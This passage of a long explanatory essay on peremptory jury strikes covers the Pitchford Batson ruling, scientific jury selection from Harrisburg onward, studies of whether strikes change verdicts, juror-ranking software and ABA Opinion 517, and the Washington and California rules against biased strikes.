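The disagreement was over whether Pitchford's lawyers had stayed silent or Loper had stopped them. Mississippi argued that the lawyers had preserved their objection but not the argument that the prosecutor's reasons were pretexts. Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, said that this "slices *Batson* way too thin", because once a prosecutor has given his reasons, the only objection left is that they are not the real ones. He also thought that a lawyer could reasonably stop talking after the judge had told him that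 the objection was on the record.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with three others, read the same pages differently. When the lawyers returned to the subject at the end, they only repeated their first argument, that one Black juror was too few for a county that was 40 percent Black. They never named a white juror for comparison. Elsewhere in the transcript they interrupted freely, even cutting off the judge. One of them later wrote that she had failed to challenge the reasons as pretextual.

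Her statement is less damaging than it looks, because she made it in support of a later attempt to overturn the conviction, when admitting a mistake could help her client. Gorsuch has a stronger point about what the lawyers said, since the transcript contains no comparison. But the transcript also shows that Loper moved on before anyone could offer one. The defence could have been more insistent, but Loper, as the judge, had to decide whether Evans was telling the truth, and nothing Loper said suggests that he made that decision.

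### The limits on federal review

Pitchford's case reached the Supreme Court through habeas corpus, a procedure in which a prisoner asks a federal court to rule that the state is holding him unlawfully. Under the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, a prisoner whose claim has already been rejected in state court must show that the state court unreasonably applied law the Supreme Court had clearly established, or unreasonably determined the facts from the evidence it had. A mistake alone does not meet either test. Under the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, an application of law is unreasonable only if no fair-minded judge could have reached the same conclusion.

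Michael Mills, a federal district judge, found in 2023 that Pitchford had met this standard and overturned the conviction. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, unanimously disagreed. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary when it took the case, the Fifth Circuit held that the waiver finding was reasonable and that Loper had implicitly ruled on each strike. Loper did say he found no violation, but his only stated ground was that the reasons were race-neutral, which settles only the second step.

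The Supreme Court sided with Mills by five votes to four on 28 May 2026, holding that the Mississippi court had been unreasonable on both the law and the facts. This is the weakest part of the majority opinion, because it is awkward to say that no fair-minded judge could adopt a reading of the transcript that four justices and three appeals judges all think is reasonable. Gorsuch also complained that the majority never identified the precedent that Mississippi's waiver rule supposedly violated. Flowers didn't have to show that the state court had been unreasonable, because his case came to the Court on direct appeal. Miller-El did have to show this, and he succeeded with far more evidence than Pitchford has yet been able to present.

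The ruling decides only that Pitchford did not waive his argument. The Court did not find that Evans had discriminated. The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment, *Terry Pitchford v. Burl Cain* (2026), returns the case to the Fifth Circuit for "further proceedings". The Equal Justice Initiative incorrectly reported that the Court had sent it back for a new trial. As Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case* explains, the Fifth Circuit can no longer rely on waiver, but Pitchford is not guaranteed a new trial.

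The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have ruled again by early October 2026. A court may now have to decide whether Evans's reasons in February 2006 were sincere. Evans has retired and is unlikely to remember why he preferred one prospective juror to another twenty years ago. The transcript and his marked list are likely to be better evidence than any testimony he could give now.

### What a defendant needs to win

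| | Miller-El | Flowers | Pitchford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black panel members struck | 10 of 11 | 5 of 6 at the sixth trial | 4 of 5 |
| Evidence from outside the trial | Office manual and testimony about the office | Strikes in earlier trials | Evans's record in *Flowers*, which Mills considered |
| Comparison with white jurors | Decisive | One of four grounds | No majority of a court has ruled on it |
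| Years from trial to ruling | 19 | 9 | 20 |
| Result in the Supreme Court | Entitled to a new trial | Conviction overturned | Waiver finding overturned |

In all three cases, prosecutors struck at least four-fifths of the eligible Black panel members, and the lower courts upheld the strikes. These numbers raised suspicion, but Miller-El and Flowers won because they could also show that prosecutors had treated similar white people differently. Such a comparison requires a similar white juror whom the prosecutor accepted and a complete transcript of voir dire, including the questioning of jurors whom nobody struck.

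Evidence from outside the trial helped because it made an innocent explanation for the strikes less believable. Such evidence accumulates slowly, so it favours defendants whose prosecutor has a long and documented career. A defendant facing a new prosecutor who strikes the same people for the same motive has no such record to cite.

Most other defendants probably can't spend that long trying to prove discrimination. A man serving four years for burglary would be free long before a case like Miller-El's was over, and he would usually have no lawyer after his first appeal. Prisoners on death row are more likely to have lawyers who will pursue their cases for decades.

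Mississippi's courts are still dealing with claims like these. In June 2026, Justice Sonia Sotomayor criticised the standard that the state's supreme court had applied in the case of Tony Terrell Clark, whom a jury of eleven white people and one Black person had convicted, according to Raw Story's *Justice Sonia Sotomayor blasts Mississippi's Supreme Court over racial bias* (2026). That September, the ACLU of Mississippi and others urged the court to consider the claim of Willie Manning, who went on trial in 1994. Prosecutors had struck six of the nine Black panel members, and their stated reasons included reading *Ebony* or *Jet*, magazines with a mainly Black readership.

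## The Harrisburg trial and the work of jury consultants

The lawyers in these cases judged prospective jurors by what they heard in court and by their own assumptions about groups. In the winter of 1971–72, a team of social scientists tried to improve on this by surveying the community first. They volunteered to help defend the Harrisburg Seven, a group of antiwar activists that included Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest. The government had accused the seven of conspiring to commit several crimes, including destroying draft records and kidnapping Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser.

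The sociologist Jay Schulman led the team, which included the psychologist Richard Christie. Cleary writes in *Scientific Jury Selection* that the team believed in the activists' cause and suspected the government of choosing Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, for the trial because it was so conservative. Their polling suggested that eight in ten registered voters there held views unfavourable to the defence. The trial usually counts as the first use of social science to pick a jury, although Fukurai, Butler and Krooth list the 1968 trial of Huey Newton, a leader of the Black Panthers, as an earlier example.

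The team took names from voter lists, interviewed people by phone and interviewed some of them a second time. Cleary puts the total at more than 1,000 people. Schulman and Christie mentioned 840 phone interviews in MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection* (1974), so the larger figure may include the second round. The team then looked for traits that went with sympathy for the defendants. Women and Democrats tended to be more sympathetic, while religious people, college graduates and subscribers to *Reader's Digest* tended to be less. The defence probably learned something from the survey, since a lawyer working from instinct might have wanted college graduates on an antiwar case.

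A profile of this kind describes averages, so the lawyers still had to judge each prospective juror, and the questioning gave them plenty of information. TIME's *To Pick a Jury of Twelve* reported that prospective jurors faced hard questions about war, particularly the Vietnam War. One man called himself open-minded and added that he had belonged to the Patriotic Order of the Sons of America for 44 years.

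Schulman used much the same method in 1973 for a group of antiwar veterans on trial in Gainesville, Florida. According to The Texas Observer (1973), he polled a random sample of voters, checked the sample against the town's known makeup, and worked out a way to rate each juror by age, race, sex, employment and other traits.

The Harrisburg jury could not agree on most of the charges and convicted only on a minor one, smuggling letters out of prison. Zeisel and Diamond pointed out in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978) that one of the jurors who held out for conviction was the mother of four conscientious objectors. She must have looked close to ideal for the defence, since the survey favoured women and her children had refused to fight.

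### Why one hung jury proves little

If the poll was right and the court had seated twelve voters at random, about 93 percent of such juries would have included at least one person without unfavourable views. But a lone dissenter usually gives in, and earlier research cited by Zeisel and Diamond found that a jury is unlikely to deadlock unless four or five jurors are in the minority on the first vote. About one random jury in five would have had at least four such people. Without the survey, a hung jury was therefore less likely than not, but still a real possibility. This estimate assumes that jurors would have voted according to their opinions of the defendants, whatever the evidence.

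Nobody knows what a jury chosen without the survey would have done, and the same is true of every later case that consultants count as a success. Cleary adds that clients who can afford a consultant can usually afford better lawyers too, and that a lawyer careful enough to hire a consultant is probably careful about everything else.

The consultants often did more than help pick the jury. In 1975 a North Carolina jury took barely an hour to acquit Joan Little, a Black woman accused of murder. The psychologist John McConahay and his colleagues had built a profile of the ideal juror for her defence, but they had also surveyed the original county, found unusually strong racial prejudice, and helped get the trial moved. The move may have helped her more than the profile did. In the Wounded Knee case, according to MPR, the trial of American Indian leaders was also moved, to St. Paul, because of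 hostility towards Indians in South Dakota.

### What a consultant does

Trial consulting became a business in the 1980s, and most of the work is now in civil cases where a lot of money is at stake. For example, a consultant for a manufacturer facing a large claim over a faulty heater might begin with a phone survey of 200 to 300 local people eligible for jury duty. The interviewer reads each person a summary of the case, then asks what they think of it, whether they have heard of the company, and what their background and personality are. The consultant then uses regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several traits, to estimate which kinds of people favour the company.

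The sample is small for estimating opinion within subgroups. If 50 of 250 respondents are parents of young children, the margin of error on that group's opinion is about 14 percentage points. A consultant who tests twenty traits should also expect about one to look significant by chance.

Focus groups and mock trials come next. Paid local people hear parts of the case or a full rehearsal and say how they would vote. A mock trial is more like a real trial than a case summary read over the phone, but it costs more and involves fewer people. It also lets the lawyers find out which arguments fail to persuade.

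Once the consultant has the names of the panel, they can research individual jurors by searching voter registration, property and court records and reading what the jurors have posted publicly online. Some consultants also drive past jurors' homes to take photographs or talk to their neighbours and colleagues, which critics say invades jurors' privacy. In most trials there is little time for this research, because the lawyers first see the list on the day of voir dire. If the judge allows a written questionnaire, the consultant can draft questions based on the traits that mattered in the survey.

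In court, the consultant combines the profile, the research and the juror's answers into a rating and advises the lawyer whom to strike first. Some of this is less scientific than it sounds. Jo-Ellan Dimitrius, who worked for O.J. Simpson's defence, wrote that reading people is "neither a science nor an innate gift", and described it as noticing patterns in how they look, move and talk. Cleary quotes a review of the field that lists astrology among the methods consultants have used.

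### Ranking jurors with software

Software can now do part of this work by scoring and ranking the panel. Wilson Elser's *How Model Rule 8.4(g) Applies to Peremptory Challenges in Jury Selection* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, calls AI tools for jury selection increasingly common. A program can read public records and posts faster than a person, which matters when the list arrives on the morning of the trial. There seems to be no published independent test of whether its rankings predict votes.

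Such a test would be hard to run. Struck jurors never vote, and courts usually don't record how individual jurors voted before they reached agreement. A vendor could train a program on survey answers or mock trials and report how well it predicts new ones. That would be some evidence, but people who answer a survey have not sat through a trial. A vendor who points to clients' victories has the same problem as the Harrisburg team, since nobody knows how those trials would have ended without the program.

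### Who pays

Cleary cites a 1999 estimate that trial consulting was a $400 million industry with more than 400 firms and more than 700 practitioners, so the average firm was tiny. Fees have ranged from $2,000 for basic help at some firms to $500,000. Both sides usually hire a consultant in large civil suits, and many lawyers regard this as standard practice, but an ordinary defendant in a burglary trial rarely has one.

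High fees show only that clients think jury consultants might help, though consultants sometimes cite the fees as evidence that their service works. A client with enough at stake should pay for even a very small improvement. In 1980 the telephone company MCI used a consultant in its suit against AT&T and won $600 million. With that much at risk, a $500,000 fee is worth paying if it raises the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. No company could detect such a small effect from its own cases.

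The American Society of Trial Consultants (ASTC) defends peremptory strikes as necessary for an impartial jury. It may be right, but its members would lose business if courts abolished the strikes.

### Asking the jurors who were struck

To find out whether strikes change verdicts, a researcher has to know how the struck jurors would have voted. In 12 criminal trials before three federal judges in Chicago, Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond asked the struck jurors to stay and watch from the front row of the public seats. These shadow jurors saw the exhibits, left the room whenever the real jury did, and cast a secret vote at the end before discussing the case. The lawyers had submitted their strikes on paper, so the shadow jurors didn't know which side had removed them and couldn't vote out of resentment. Almost 90 percent of those the judges invited agreed to take part.

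Zeisel and Diamond then reconstructed the jury that would have sat without strikes, which was the first twelve people to survive the challenges for cause. In a trial of a couple accused of preparing false tax returns, seven of those twelve had served on the real jury, which first voted 11 to 1 for conviction. They did not know how each of the seven had voted, so they applied the same ratio and counted 6.4 guilty votes. The other five had been struck. Four of them had split two and two. The fifth had declined to take part, and they assigned him a quarter of a guilty vote because one of the four other jurors struck by the prosecutor had voted guilty. The total was 8.65 guilty votes out of twelve, or 72 percent.

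The last step was to estimate the likely verdict from the first vote. Zeisel and Harry Kalven's earlier study of 225 trials had found that the side with a majority on the first vote nearly always won. On that basis, the reconstructed jury had an 89 percent chance of convicting the couple and the real one had a 97 percent chance, so the strikes had made a conviction slightly more likely.

In seven of the twelve trials, the strikes changed the chance of conviction by eight percentage points or less. In the other five, they lowered it by at least 13 points. The largest change was in the trial of a politician accused of extortion and tax evasion, whom the real jury acquitted and the reconstructed jury would probably have convicted.

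Zeisel and Diamond also scored the lawyers. A lawyer who removed as many hostile jurors as his strikes allowed would get +100, one who left the balance of the panel unchanged would get 0, and one who removed only friendly jurors would get −100. The prosecutors averaged −0.5, about what they would have scored by striking people at random, and the defence lawyers averaged +17. Individual scores varied widely, from −61 to +62 for prosecutors and from −62 to +48 for defence lawyers. The table shows the five trials in which the strikes made a large difference.

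| Charge | Chance of conviction without strikes | Chance of conviction after strikes | Prosecutor's score | Defence lawyer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft evasion | 41% | 23% | +23 | +46 |
| Buying a stolen television | 42% | 11% | −20 | +44 |
| Mail-order fraud | 55% | 42% | −61 | −11 |
| Delaying the mail | 17% | 2% | +62 | +36 |
| Extortion and tax evasion | 84% | 12% | −61 | +19 |

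All five shifts helped the defence, partly because federal rules give it ten strikes in most felony trials and the prosecution six. If a panel of 28 is evenly divided and each side strikes only people who favour the other, the jury will have eight people for acquittal and four for conviction.

### Doubts about the experiment

The politician's trial is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The reconstructed jury included six jurors who had been struck, and the percentages imply that Zeisel and Diamond counted all six as guilty votes. Two of the six had not taken part, so Zeisel and Diamond had to estimate their votes.

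The votes of another group in the courtroom raise a more general doubt. Zeisel and Diamond called this group the "English jury" because English lawyers hardly ever struck jurors. Its members were left over from the panel, and nobody had questioned them individually. About 80 percent of them voted guilty, compared with 64 percent of the real and struck jurors combined. They may have been readier to convict because they knew their votes would not send anyone to prison.

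The struck jurors knew that too. If knowing it made them readier to convict, the defence's strikes would look better than they were, the prosecution's would look worse, and the real juries would look lenient by comparison. Zeisel and Diamond found roughly this pattern. They replied that the struck jurors voted guilty only slightly more often than the real ones, 66 percent compared with 61. That is reassuring, but with only 85 struck jurors the true gap could easily be ten points or more.

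The judges' opinions offer some support for the result. Each judge said how he would have decided the case, and in the five trials with large shifts, the judge would have convicted but the jury acquitted. In three of these, the ones with the largest shifts, the judge called the acquittal "without merit". The judges could not have known how the struck jurors had voted. Still, a jury that was lenient for some other reason would also have differed from both the judge and the struck jurors.

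Zeisel and Diamond acknowledged that the twelve trials in their experiment, whose lawyers had agreed to take part, were not a representative sample. The experiment makes it likely that strikes sometimes change a verdict, but it gives little idea of how often. It also cannot show whether jury consultants would have done better than the lawyers, because none were involved.

### Predicting a juror's vote

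The lawyers in Chicago had little information about the jurors, because the judges asked most of the questions and asked mainly about jobs, family and previous jury service. But lawyers have not done well in other research either. Cleary cites a 1991 study in which trial lawyers were no better at selecting jurors than undergraduates. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* found that juries with higher average incomes acquitted on fewer counts. It also found that prosecutors were right to prefer such juries, but that lawyers were mistaken about the effects of other traits.

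A consultant with a survey should be able to correct some of these mistakes, but few traits predict votes in every kind of case. Men convict more often than women in some types of trial and less often in others. A juror who believes that people generally get what they deserve may be hard on the defendant or on the victim. A juror who resembles the defendant may sympathise with him or be angry with him for letting down people like them.

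Jurors' attitudes towards the issues in the case are usually a better guide to their votes. In rape trials, for instance, attitudes to rape predict jurors' votes better than their sex does. Research on major drug trials suggests that longer questioning may raise the accuracy of predictions from chance (50 percent) to 78 percent. That is as much a reason to ask more questions in open court, where both sides hear the answers, as to hire a consultant. The gain depends on honest answers, and a juror with an embarrassing prejudice has good reason to hide it.

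Lawyers trained to use survey-style profiles have been tested against lawyers using their usual methods on four simulated cases.

Training improved the lawyers' predictions of jurors' votes in a drug case and a court-martial, but not in a murder case or a drunk-driving case. It helped most where jurors' traits and votes were closely linked, and a consultant cannot know in advance whether they will be in a new case.

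The evidence matters more to the verdict than the makeup of the jury. *A Jury of One* draws on a survey of about 3,500 jurors in four large urban courts, where votes closely followed the strength of the evidence, whether the jurors or the judge rated it. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* found that the makeup of the jury explained less of the variation in verdicts than the evidence did.

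### What a small edge is worth

Cleary reports estimates that jury selection accounts for 5 to 15 percent of the variation in verdicts, and concludes that consultants have little room to make a difference. But such percentages can make a trait seem less useful for predicting votes than it is. If the estimates applied to individual votes and jurors were evenly divided, a trait that explained 5 percent of the variation would let a lawyer guess 61 percent of votes correctly, compared with 50 percent by chance. A trait that explained 15 percent would let him guess 69 percent correctly.

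If 18 people remain on a panel, nine leaning toward conviction and nine toward acquittal, and the defence uses its last six strikes at random, it will on average remove three from each camp and leave a jury split six to six. If it is right 61 to 69 percent of the time, it will remove about four hostile jurors, leaving roughly five for conviction and seven for acquittal.

One vote can matter a lot when the first ballot is almost evenly split. On the curve that Zeisel and Diamond used, a jury with six guilty votes on the first ballot has a 42 percent chance of convicting, compared with 23 percent for a jury with five. When the evidence is strong, one vote hardly matters, since the chance of conviction is 97 percent with eleven guilty votes and 94 percent with ten.

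This is the best argument for hiring a consultant, but it has weaknesses. Zeisel and Diamond drew the curve freehand, and only about nine of the 225 trials behind it began with an even split, so its steepest part is based on very few cases. Trials that begin evenly split also seem to be uncommon. The calculation compares the consultant with a coin toss, but the client's alternative is a lawyer who may already have some skill. If the other side also hires a consultant, much of the advantage may disappear.

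Still, a defendant facing a long sentence can't know beforehand whether his case will be close. Kostyshak and Sukhatme also found that defendants who ran out of strikes fared worse, which suggests that jurors' leanings matter in a fair number of ordinary trials.

### When the lawyer answers for someone else's advice

A lawyer who follows a consultant's list may strike people for reasons he does not know. The American Bar Association (ABA) addressed this on 9 July 2025 in Formal Opinion 517. The opinion interprets Model Rule 8.4(g), which makes it professional misconduct for a lawyer to discriminate in legal practice when he knows, or reasonably should know, that he is doing so. The ABA's model rules bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them, and its opinions are advisory.

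The rule makes an exception for "legitimate" advocacy, but the opinion holds that a strike forbidden by *Batson* or another jury selection law never qualifies, according to ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*.

If the manufacturer in the heater case tells its lawyer to keep women off the jury, he has to refuse. If its consultant recommends striking three Black jurors because they seemed bored, but wants to keep several white jurors who also seemed bored to the lawyer, he has to ask why the consultant treats them differently. If the explanation looks like a pretext, he may not make the strikes. He can't defend himself by saying he was only following advice, because the test is what a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer would have known.

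The same test applies to software. The opinion considers a program that ranks jurors in a discriminatory way without the lawyer's knowledge, and says the lawyer should use due diligence to understand in general how the program works. Wilson Elser warns that a lawyer who relies blindly on such a program risks both a Batson violation and an ethics complaint.

A ruling that upholds a Batson objection does not prove that the lawyer committed misconduct. The burden of proof is higher in a disciplinary case, and the lawyer may be able to explain his strikes more fully there than during jury selection.

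Under the opinion, a lawyer may still strike jurors on any ground that the law of jury selection allows, even though Rule 8.4(g) lists age, disability, marital status and socioeconomic status alongside race and sex. *ABA Says Unlawful Jury Selection Bias Not ‘Legitimate Advocacy’* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that courts have accepted strikes based on age and marital status. The ABA reasoned that a broader reading of the rule would be too vague and might deter lawyers from making lawful strikes. In many courts, a lawyer could therefore lawfully strike poorer jurors, although discriminating against his own poorer employees might break the rule.

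### Scores built from lawful traits

Schulman's Gainesville ratings included race and sex, years before the Supreme Court forbade strikes based on either. A formula that leaves out race today can still sort jurors by race, because other traits can act as proxies for it.

Suppose a panel has ten Black and thirty white members, and a program gives low scores to people from one neighbourhood. Eight of the Black members and six of the white members live there. If the lawyer strikes six of these fourteen people at random, he will remove, on average, about 34 percent of the Black panel members and 9 percent of the white ones. The program has no information on anyone's race, and the lawyer may never have thought about race.

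A juror's neighbourhood may also be a useful predictor. Kostyshak and Sukhatme cite research which found that Black defendants received longer sentences because juries had too many people from mostly white, high-income neighbourhoods. A defence lawyer who read it would have an honest reason to strike jurors from those neighbourhoods, and a prosecutor could have one to strike jurors from other areas.

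Such strikes would be hard to challenge under *Batson*, because the lawyer can say that the juror had a low score, which is race-neutral on its face. Comparative juror analysis would not help much, since the more consistently the lawyer strikes the jurors with the lowest scores, the less evidence of pretext there will be. A program could also produce such strikes without anyone intending it, unlike the North Carolina prosecutors' notes on neighbourhoods and colleges.

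A lawyer could know that the program uses addresses, occupations and public posts and still not know how its rankings differ by race. To find out, he would have to record each juror's race and compare the scores. Georgia's prosecutors also claimed an innocent reason for marking race on their jury lists in Foster's case, so a lawyer who makes this check should record why he did it and what he changed as a result.

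If he finds a large gap, he can drop the traits that cause it, but the scores may then predict votes less well, and his client is paying for accurate predictions. Neither *Batson* nor Opinion 517 clearly requires him to stop using a lawful trait that he honestly believes is relevant. Unlike a hunch, a score leaves a record that an expert could test. But consultants often treat their methods as trade secrets, and a defendant who objects to a strike may not even know that the other side used a program.

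## Washington and California rewrite the test

The federal test does not stop a lawyer from unintentionally removing jurors by race, whether through a hunch or a computer score. In 2013 the Washington Supreme Court upheld a strike against the only Black person on a panel but admitted that its procedures for stopping racial strikes were too weak. Justice Johnson (2025) recalled in *State v. Bell* that by then the state's appellate courts had heard more than 40 cases with Batson claims and had never reversed a conviction because a trial judge wrongly rejected such a claim.

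Salvador Mungia, then a lawyer in Tacoma, said in Inlander's *Of His Peers* that to uphold an objection under the federal test, "the judge has to be the bad guy". In 2018 the Washington Supreme Court adopted General Rule 37, which lets a judge refuse a strike without accusing anyone.

### General Rule 37

The rule applies to both sides' strikes in every jury trial, civil or criminal. Under Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection*, a lawyer objects by citing the rule, and the judge may also object. The side that made the strike must then give its reasons. The objector doesn't have to make a prima facie case first, so a prosecutor who strikes the only two Black people on a panel has to explain the strikes if anyone objects.

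The judge then decides whether an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in the strike. If so, the judge must deny the strike, even if he believes the lawyer acted in good faith.

Under the rule, this observer knows that unconscious bias, institutional bias and deliberate discrimination have unfairly kept people off Washington juries. Some members of the Jury Selection Workgroup that advised the court wanted to put this history in a cover sheet, but most voted to include it in the observer's definition. The choice matters because someone who knew none of the history might see nothing racial in a strike against a juror who distrusts the police. According to McMurdie and colleagues, the court also considered asking whether an observer *would* see race as a factor, but chose *could*, which is easier to satisfy.

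The judge looks at much the same evidence that helped Miller-El and Flowers, such as how the lawyer questioned this juror and others, whether the lawyer kept jurors who gave similar answers, and how the lawyer has used strikes in the past. The judge should also consider whether the stated reason might be disproportionately associated with one race. Under the federal test, such an association does not make a reason unlawful.

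Seven reasons are presumptively invalid:

- previous contact with police officers
- distrust of the police, or a belief that they engage in racial profiling
- a close relationship with people who have a record of stops, arrests or convictions
- living in a high-crime neighbourhood
- having a child outside marriage
- receiving state benefits
- not being a native English speaker

This list would have applied to three of Doug Evans's four strikes against Black panel members in Pitchford's trial, two because the jurors had brothers with convictions and one because the juror was an unmarried father.

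### Reasons based on demeanour

A lawyer who wants to strike a juror for inattention, lack of eye contact, attitude, body language or confused answers must give the judge and the other side reasonable notice so that they can check the behaviour. The reason is invalid without corroboration "by the judge or opposing counsel". In the earlier example, the prosecutor who struck the bus driver for looking at his watch would have needed one of them to confirm that the driver had done so.

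The Washington Supreme Court applied this condition strictly in *Bell*, a trial for several violent crimes. A defence lawyer asked juror 39, a person of colour, what he thought of another juror's answer. He said he hadn't been paying attention and had lost track. The prosecutor struck him for that, and had struck juror 31, who was apparently white, for the same reason. The trial judge allowed the strike and said he had also noticed juror 39's mind drifting.

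In July 2025 the court ordered a new trial. Johnson noted that other jurors had asked lawyers to repeat a question without being struck for it, and that juror 39 was one of only two people of colour likely to serve. In his view, a single lapse did not justify the strike, and the judge's impression that the juror's mind was drifting was too vague to corroborate anything more than that lapse.

Mungia, by then on the court, agreed with the result. He thought one of juror 39's answers could even count as friendly to the prosecution. He presumably meant the man's statement that he would hold it against the defendant if the defence lawyer said nothing for the rest of the trial.

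The result is defensible, given how little "could" requires. But the majority's reading of the corroboration clause is hard to reconcile with the text. Johnson wrote that the judge and opposing counsel would both need to agree on further evidence of the behaviour, although the clause joins them with "or". A lawyer who has just objected to a strike has little reason to help his opponent justify it, so this reading comes close to giving the objecting lawyer a veto.

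### California's section 231.7

California's legislature passed a similar law in 2020, which became section 231.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure. It has applied to criminal trials since January 2022. A new version that took effect in January 2026 also covers civil trials and is otherwise identical, according to Appellate Defenders, Inc.'s *New Law Redefines Peremptory Challenge Procedures AB 3070 To Eradicate Implicit Bias* (2021).

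A training bulletin from San Luis Obispo County (2022) describes California's law as based on Washington's rule but going "much farther". Most of its provisions do, but its main standard is slightly less strict than Washington's. Under the California Legislature's *AB 3070* (2020), the judge must refuse a strike if there is a "substantial likelihood" that an objectively reasonable person would view race or another protected trait as a factor. The law defines this as more than a mere possibility but less than a standard of more likely than not. A judge may therefore have to refuse a strike even if he thinks a reasonable person would probably not view race as a factor.

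| | Federal test | Washington | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the judge decides | Whether the lawyer probably discriminated on purpose | Whether an observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor | Whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view a protected trait as a factor |
| Protected traits | Race, ethnicity and sex; some courts add others | Race and ethnicity | Race, ethnicity, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin and religious affiliation |
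| Presumptively invalid reasons | None | 7 | 13, plus unconfirmed reasons based on demeanour |
| Proof needed to save a listed reason | Not applicable | No set standard | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Review on appeal | Great deference to the trial judge | Afresh | Afresh, with deference only to findings of fact that the judge stated on the record |

California's longer list includes a juror's dress or appearance, unemployment, ability to speak another language, and apparent friendliness with another juror of the same group. It also includes living in any neighbourhood, not only a high-crime one, so a lawyer who openly relied on a juror's address would have to overcome the presumption.

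The thirteenth item on the list covers any reason that applies equally to a juror from another group whom the same party questioned and kept, even if the two jurors have nothing else in common. Justice Thomas's objection to such comparisons in *Miller-El* would therefore not defeat the presumption in California.

Judges may consider only the reasons the lawyer actually gave, which bars the practice Liu complained of in *Rhoades*. A reason based on demeanour is presumptively invalid unless the judge can confirm the behaviour from his own observations or those of the objecting lawyer. The lawyer who made the strike must also explain why the behaviour matters to the case. Under this wording, the trial judge's impression of juror 39 might have counted for more in California than it did in Washington.

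If an appeal court finds that the trial judge wrongly rejected an objection, it must order a new trial. The Judicial Council of California thought the standard for allowing a listed reason was too high and proposed a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) instead. A later California bill, *AB 3039*, proposed removing jurors' views on law enforcement from the list. Advocate's *The new California law on peremptory challenges* still counted thirteen reasons on the list in 2025.

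Connecticut amended its court rules so that a judge must refuse a strike that "legitimately raises the appearance" that race or ethnicity was a factor. New Jersey's rule covers every group protected by the state's anti-discrimination law or by the state or federal constitution. The judge decides whether a reasonable, fully informed person would believe that the strike was based on membership in such a group.

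### One strike under three tests

Suppose a Black woman on the panel for a robbery trial says that police once stopped her unfairly, but that she would judge an officer's evidence like anyone else's. The prosecutor strikes her. When the defence objects, the only reason he gives is what she said about the stop.

Under the federal test, the prosecutor might never have to give that reason, because one strike may not be enough for a prima facie case. If he does give it, the reason is race-neutral and plausible, so the strike will probably stand unless the defence has more evidence of discrimination, such as that he kept a white juror with a similar story.

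In Washington, the prosecutor has to give his reason as soon as the defence objects, and that reason is on the list of presumptively invalid ones. He may try to rebut the presumption, but he has nothing else to offer. An observer who knows the history behind the list could easily see race as a factor, so the judge should refuse the strike.

California's list also includes a bad experience with the police. To strike her, the prosecutor would need clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person would view his reason as unrelated to her race or any other protected trait, and that it bears on her ability to be fair. He would probably fail, because she has said that she can be fair. If he could prove that the stop had affected her fairness, he might be able to remove her for cause, without using a peremptory strike. For strikes based on the listed reasons, California has come close to fulfilling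 Burger's prediction in *Batson* that peremptory strikes would turn into challenges for cause.

The two states may differ when the struck juror is white. In *State v. Hogan*, Justice Gordon McCloud (2026) upheld a strike against a white juror in a murder trial who had criticised the police's use of force but promised to keep an open mind. The Washington Supreme Court agreed that the prosecution had relied on a listed reason, but held that the presumption against such reasons can be rebutted. The prosecution had also struck two other white jurors with similar views and kept several jurors who shared those views, including an Asian woman. The court concluded that an observer could not see race as a factor.

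In California, the same pattern could hurt the prosecution. The Asian woman belongs to a different group from the white juror, so keeping her could create a second ground for presuming the reason invalid. The prosecutor would still have to show that the white juror's views bore on the juror's ability to be fair.

California may be more lenient than Washington when the prosecutor gives an unlisted reason. Suppose the prosecutor says the Black woman works nights and may be too tired to follow the evidence, and nobody else on the panel works nights. A Washington judge who takes "could" literally would refuse the strike, but a California judge might see a mere possibility that race was a factor and allow it.

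### What has changed so far

Washington's appeal courts overturned one peremptory strike between 1995 and 2017 and at least eight between the adoption of the rule and 2023, before *Bell*, according to research that McMurdie and colleagues cite. The increase is large, but it is partly because appeal judges, who used to defer to the trial judge, now decide for themselves whether an observer could see race as a factor in the strike. The count also includes only strikes that trial judges had allowed, so it is little evidence of how often they refuse one.

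The best evidence on trials is anecdotal. McMurdie and colleagues report that some Washington lawyers have become more hesitant to use strikes, and that others faced several objections in the rule's first six months. Chief Justice Steven González wrote in 2021 that the rule seemed to be deterring racial discrimination. His view is somewhat more credible because he wants to abolish strikes and had no obvious interest in praising a rule that keeps them.

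Owens (2025), in *The Objective Observer*, reviewed every decision from 2018 to 2024 that cited the three main Washington cases on the objective observer test, which the state's courts now also apply to matters such as closing arguments. He found "zero evidence" that the test had harmed the courts or made lawyers less zealous. But written decisions are unlikely to show that a lawyer held back a strike or an argument. *The Objective Batson Standard*, a comment in the UCLA Law Review, argues that recent decisions by Washington's appeals courts threaten the test's ability to deal with unconscious bias at all.

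It is not clear whether juries have become more representative. Justice Mary Yu, concurring in *Bell*, called the results on this "mixed". The rule does not address who answers a summons. A study that Mungia cited found that people of colour were underrepresented among those reporting for jury service by about 2.9 percent in 2017 and 9.0 percent in 2021. Juries could therefore have become less diverse over those years even if the rule was working.

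Neither state seems to have published how many objections were made at trial or how many strikes judges refused, and there seem to be no California reversal figures to compare with Washington's. California's new law has applied to civil trials for only nine months.

### Disputes over the new tests

Before Washington adopted the rule, one judge in the workgroup warned that asking whether someone could see race as a factor meant asking whether it was possible, and "anything is possible". Critics of a similar proposal in Arizona argued that nearly every prospective juror belongs to some protected group, so lawyers could contest every strike. *Hogan* partly answers these objections, because the court found that an observer could not see race as a factor in the strike. But to win, prosecutors had to point to how they had treated several other jurors, and lawyers often have no such pattern to show.

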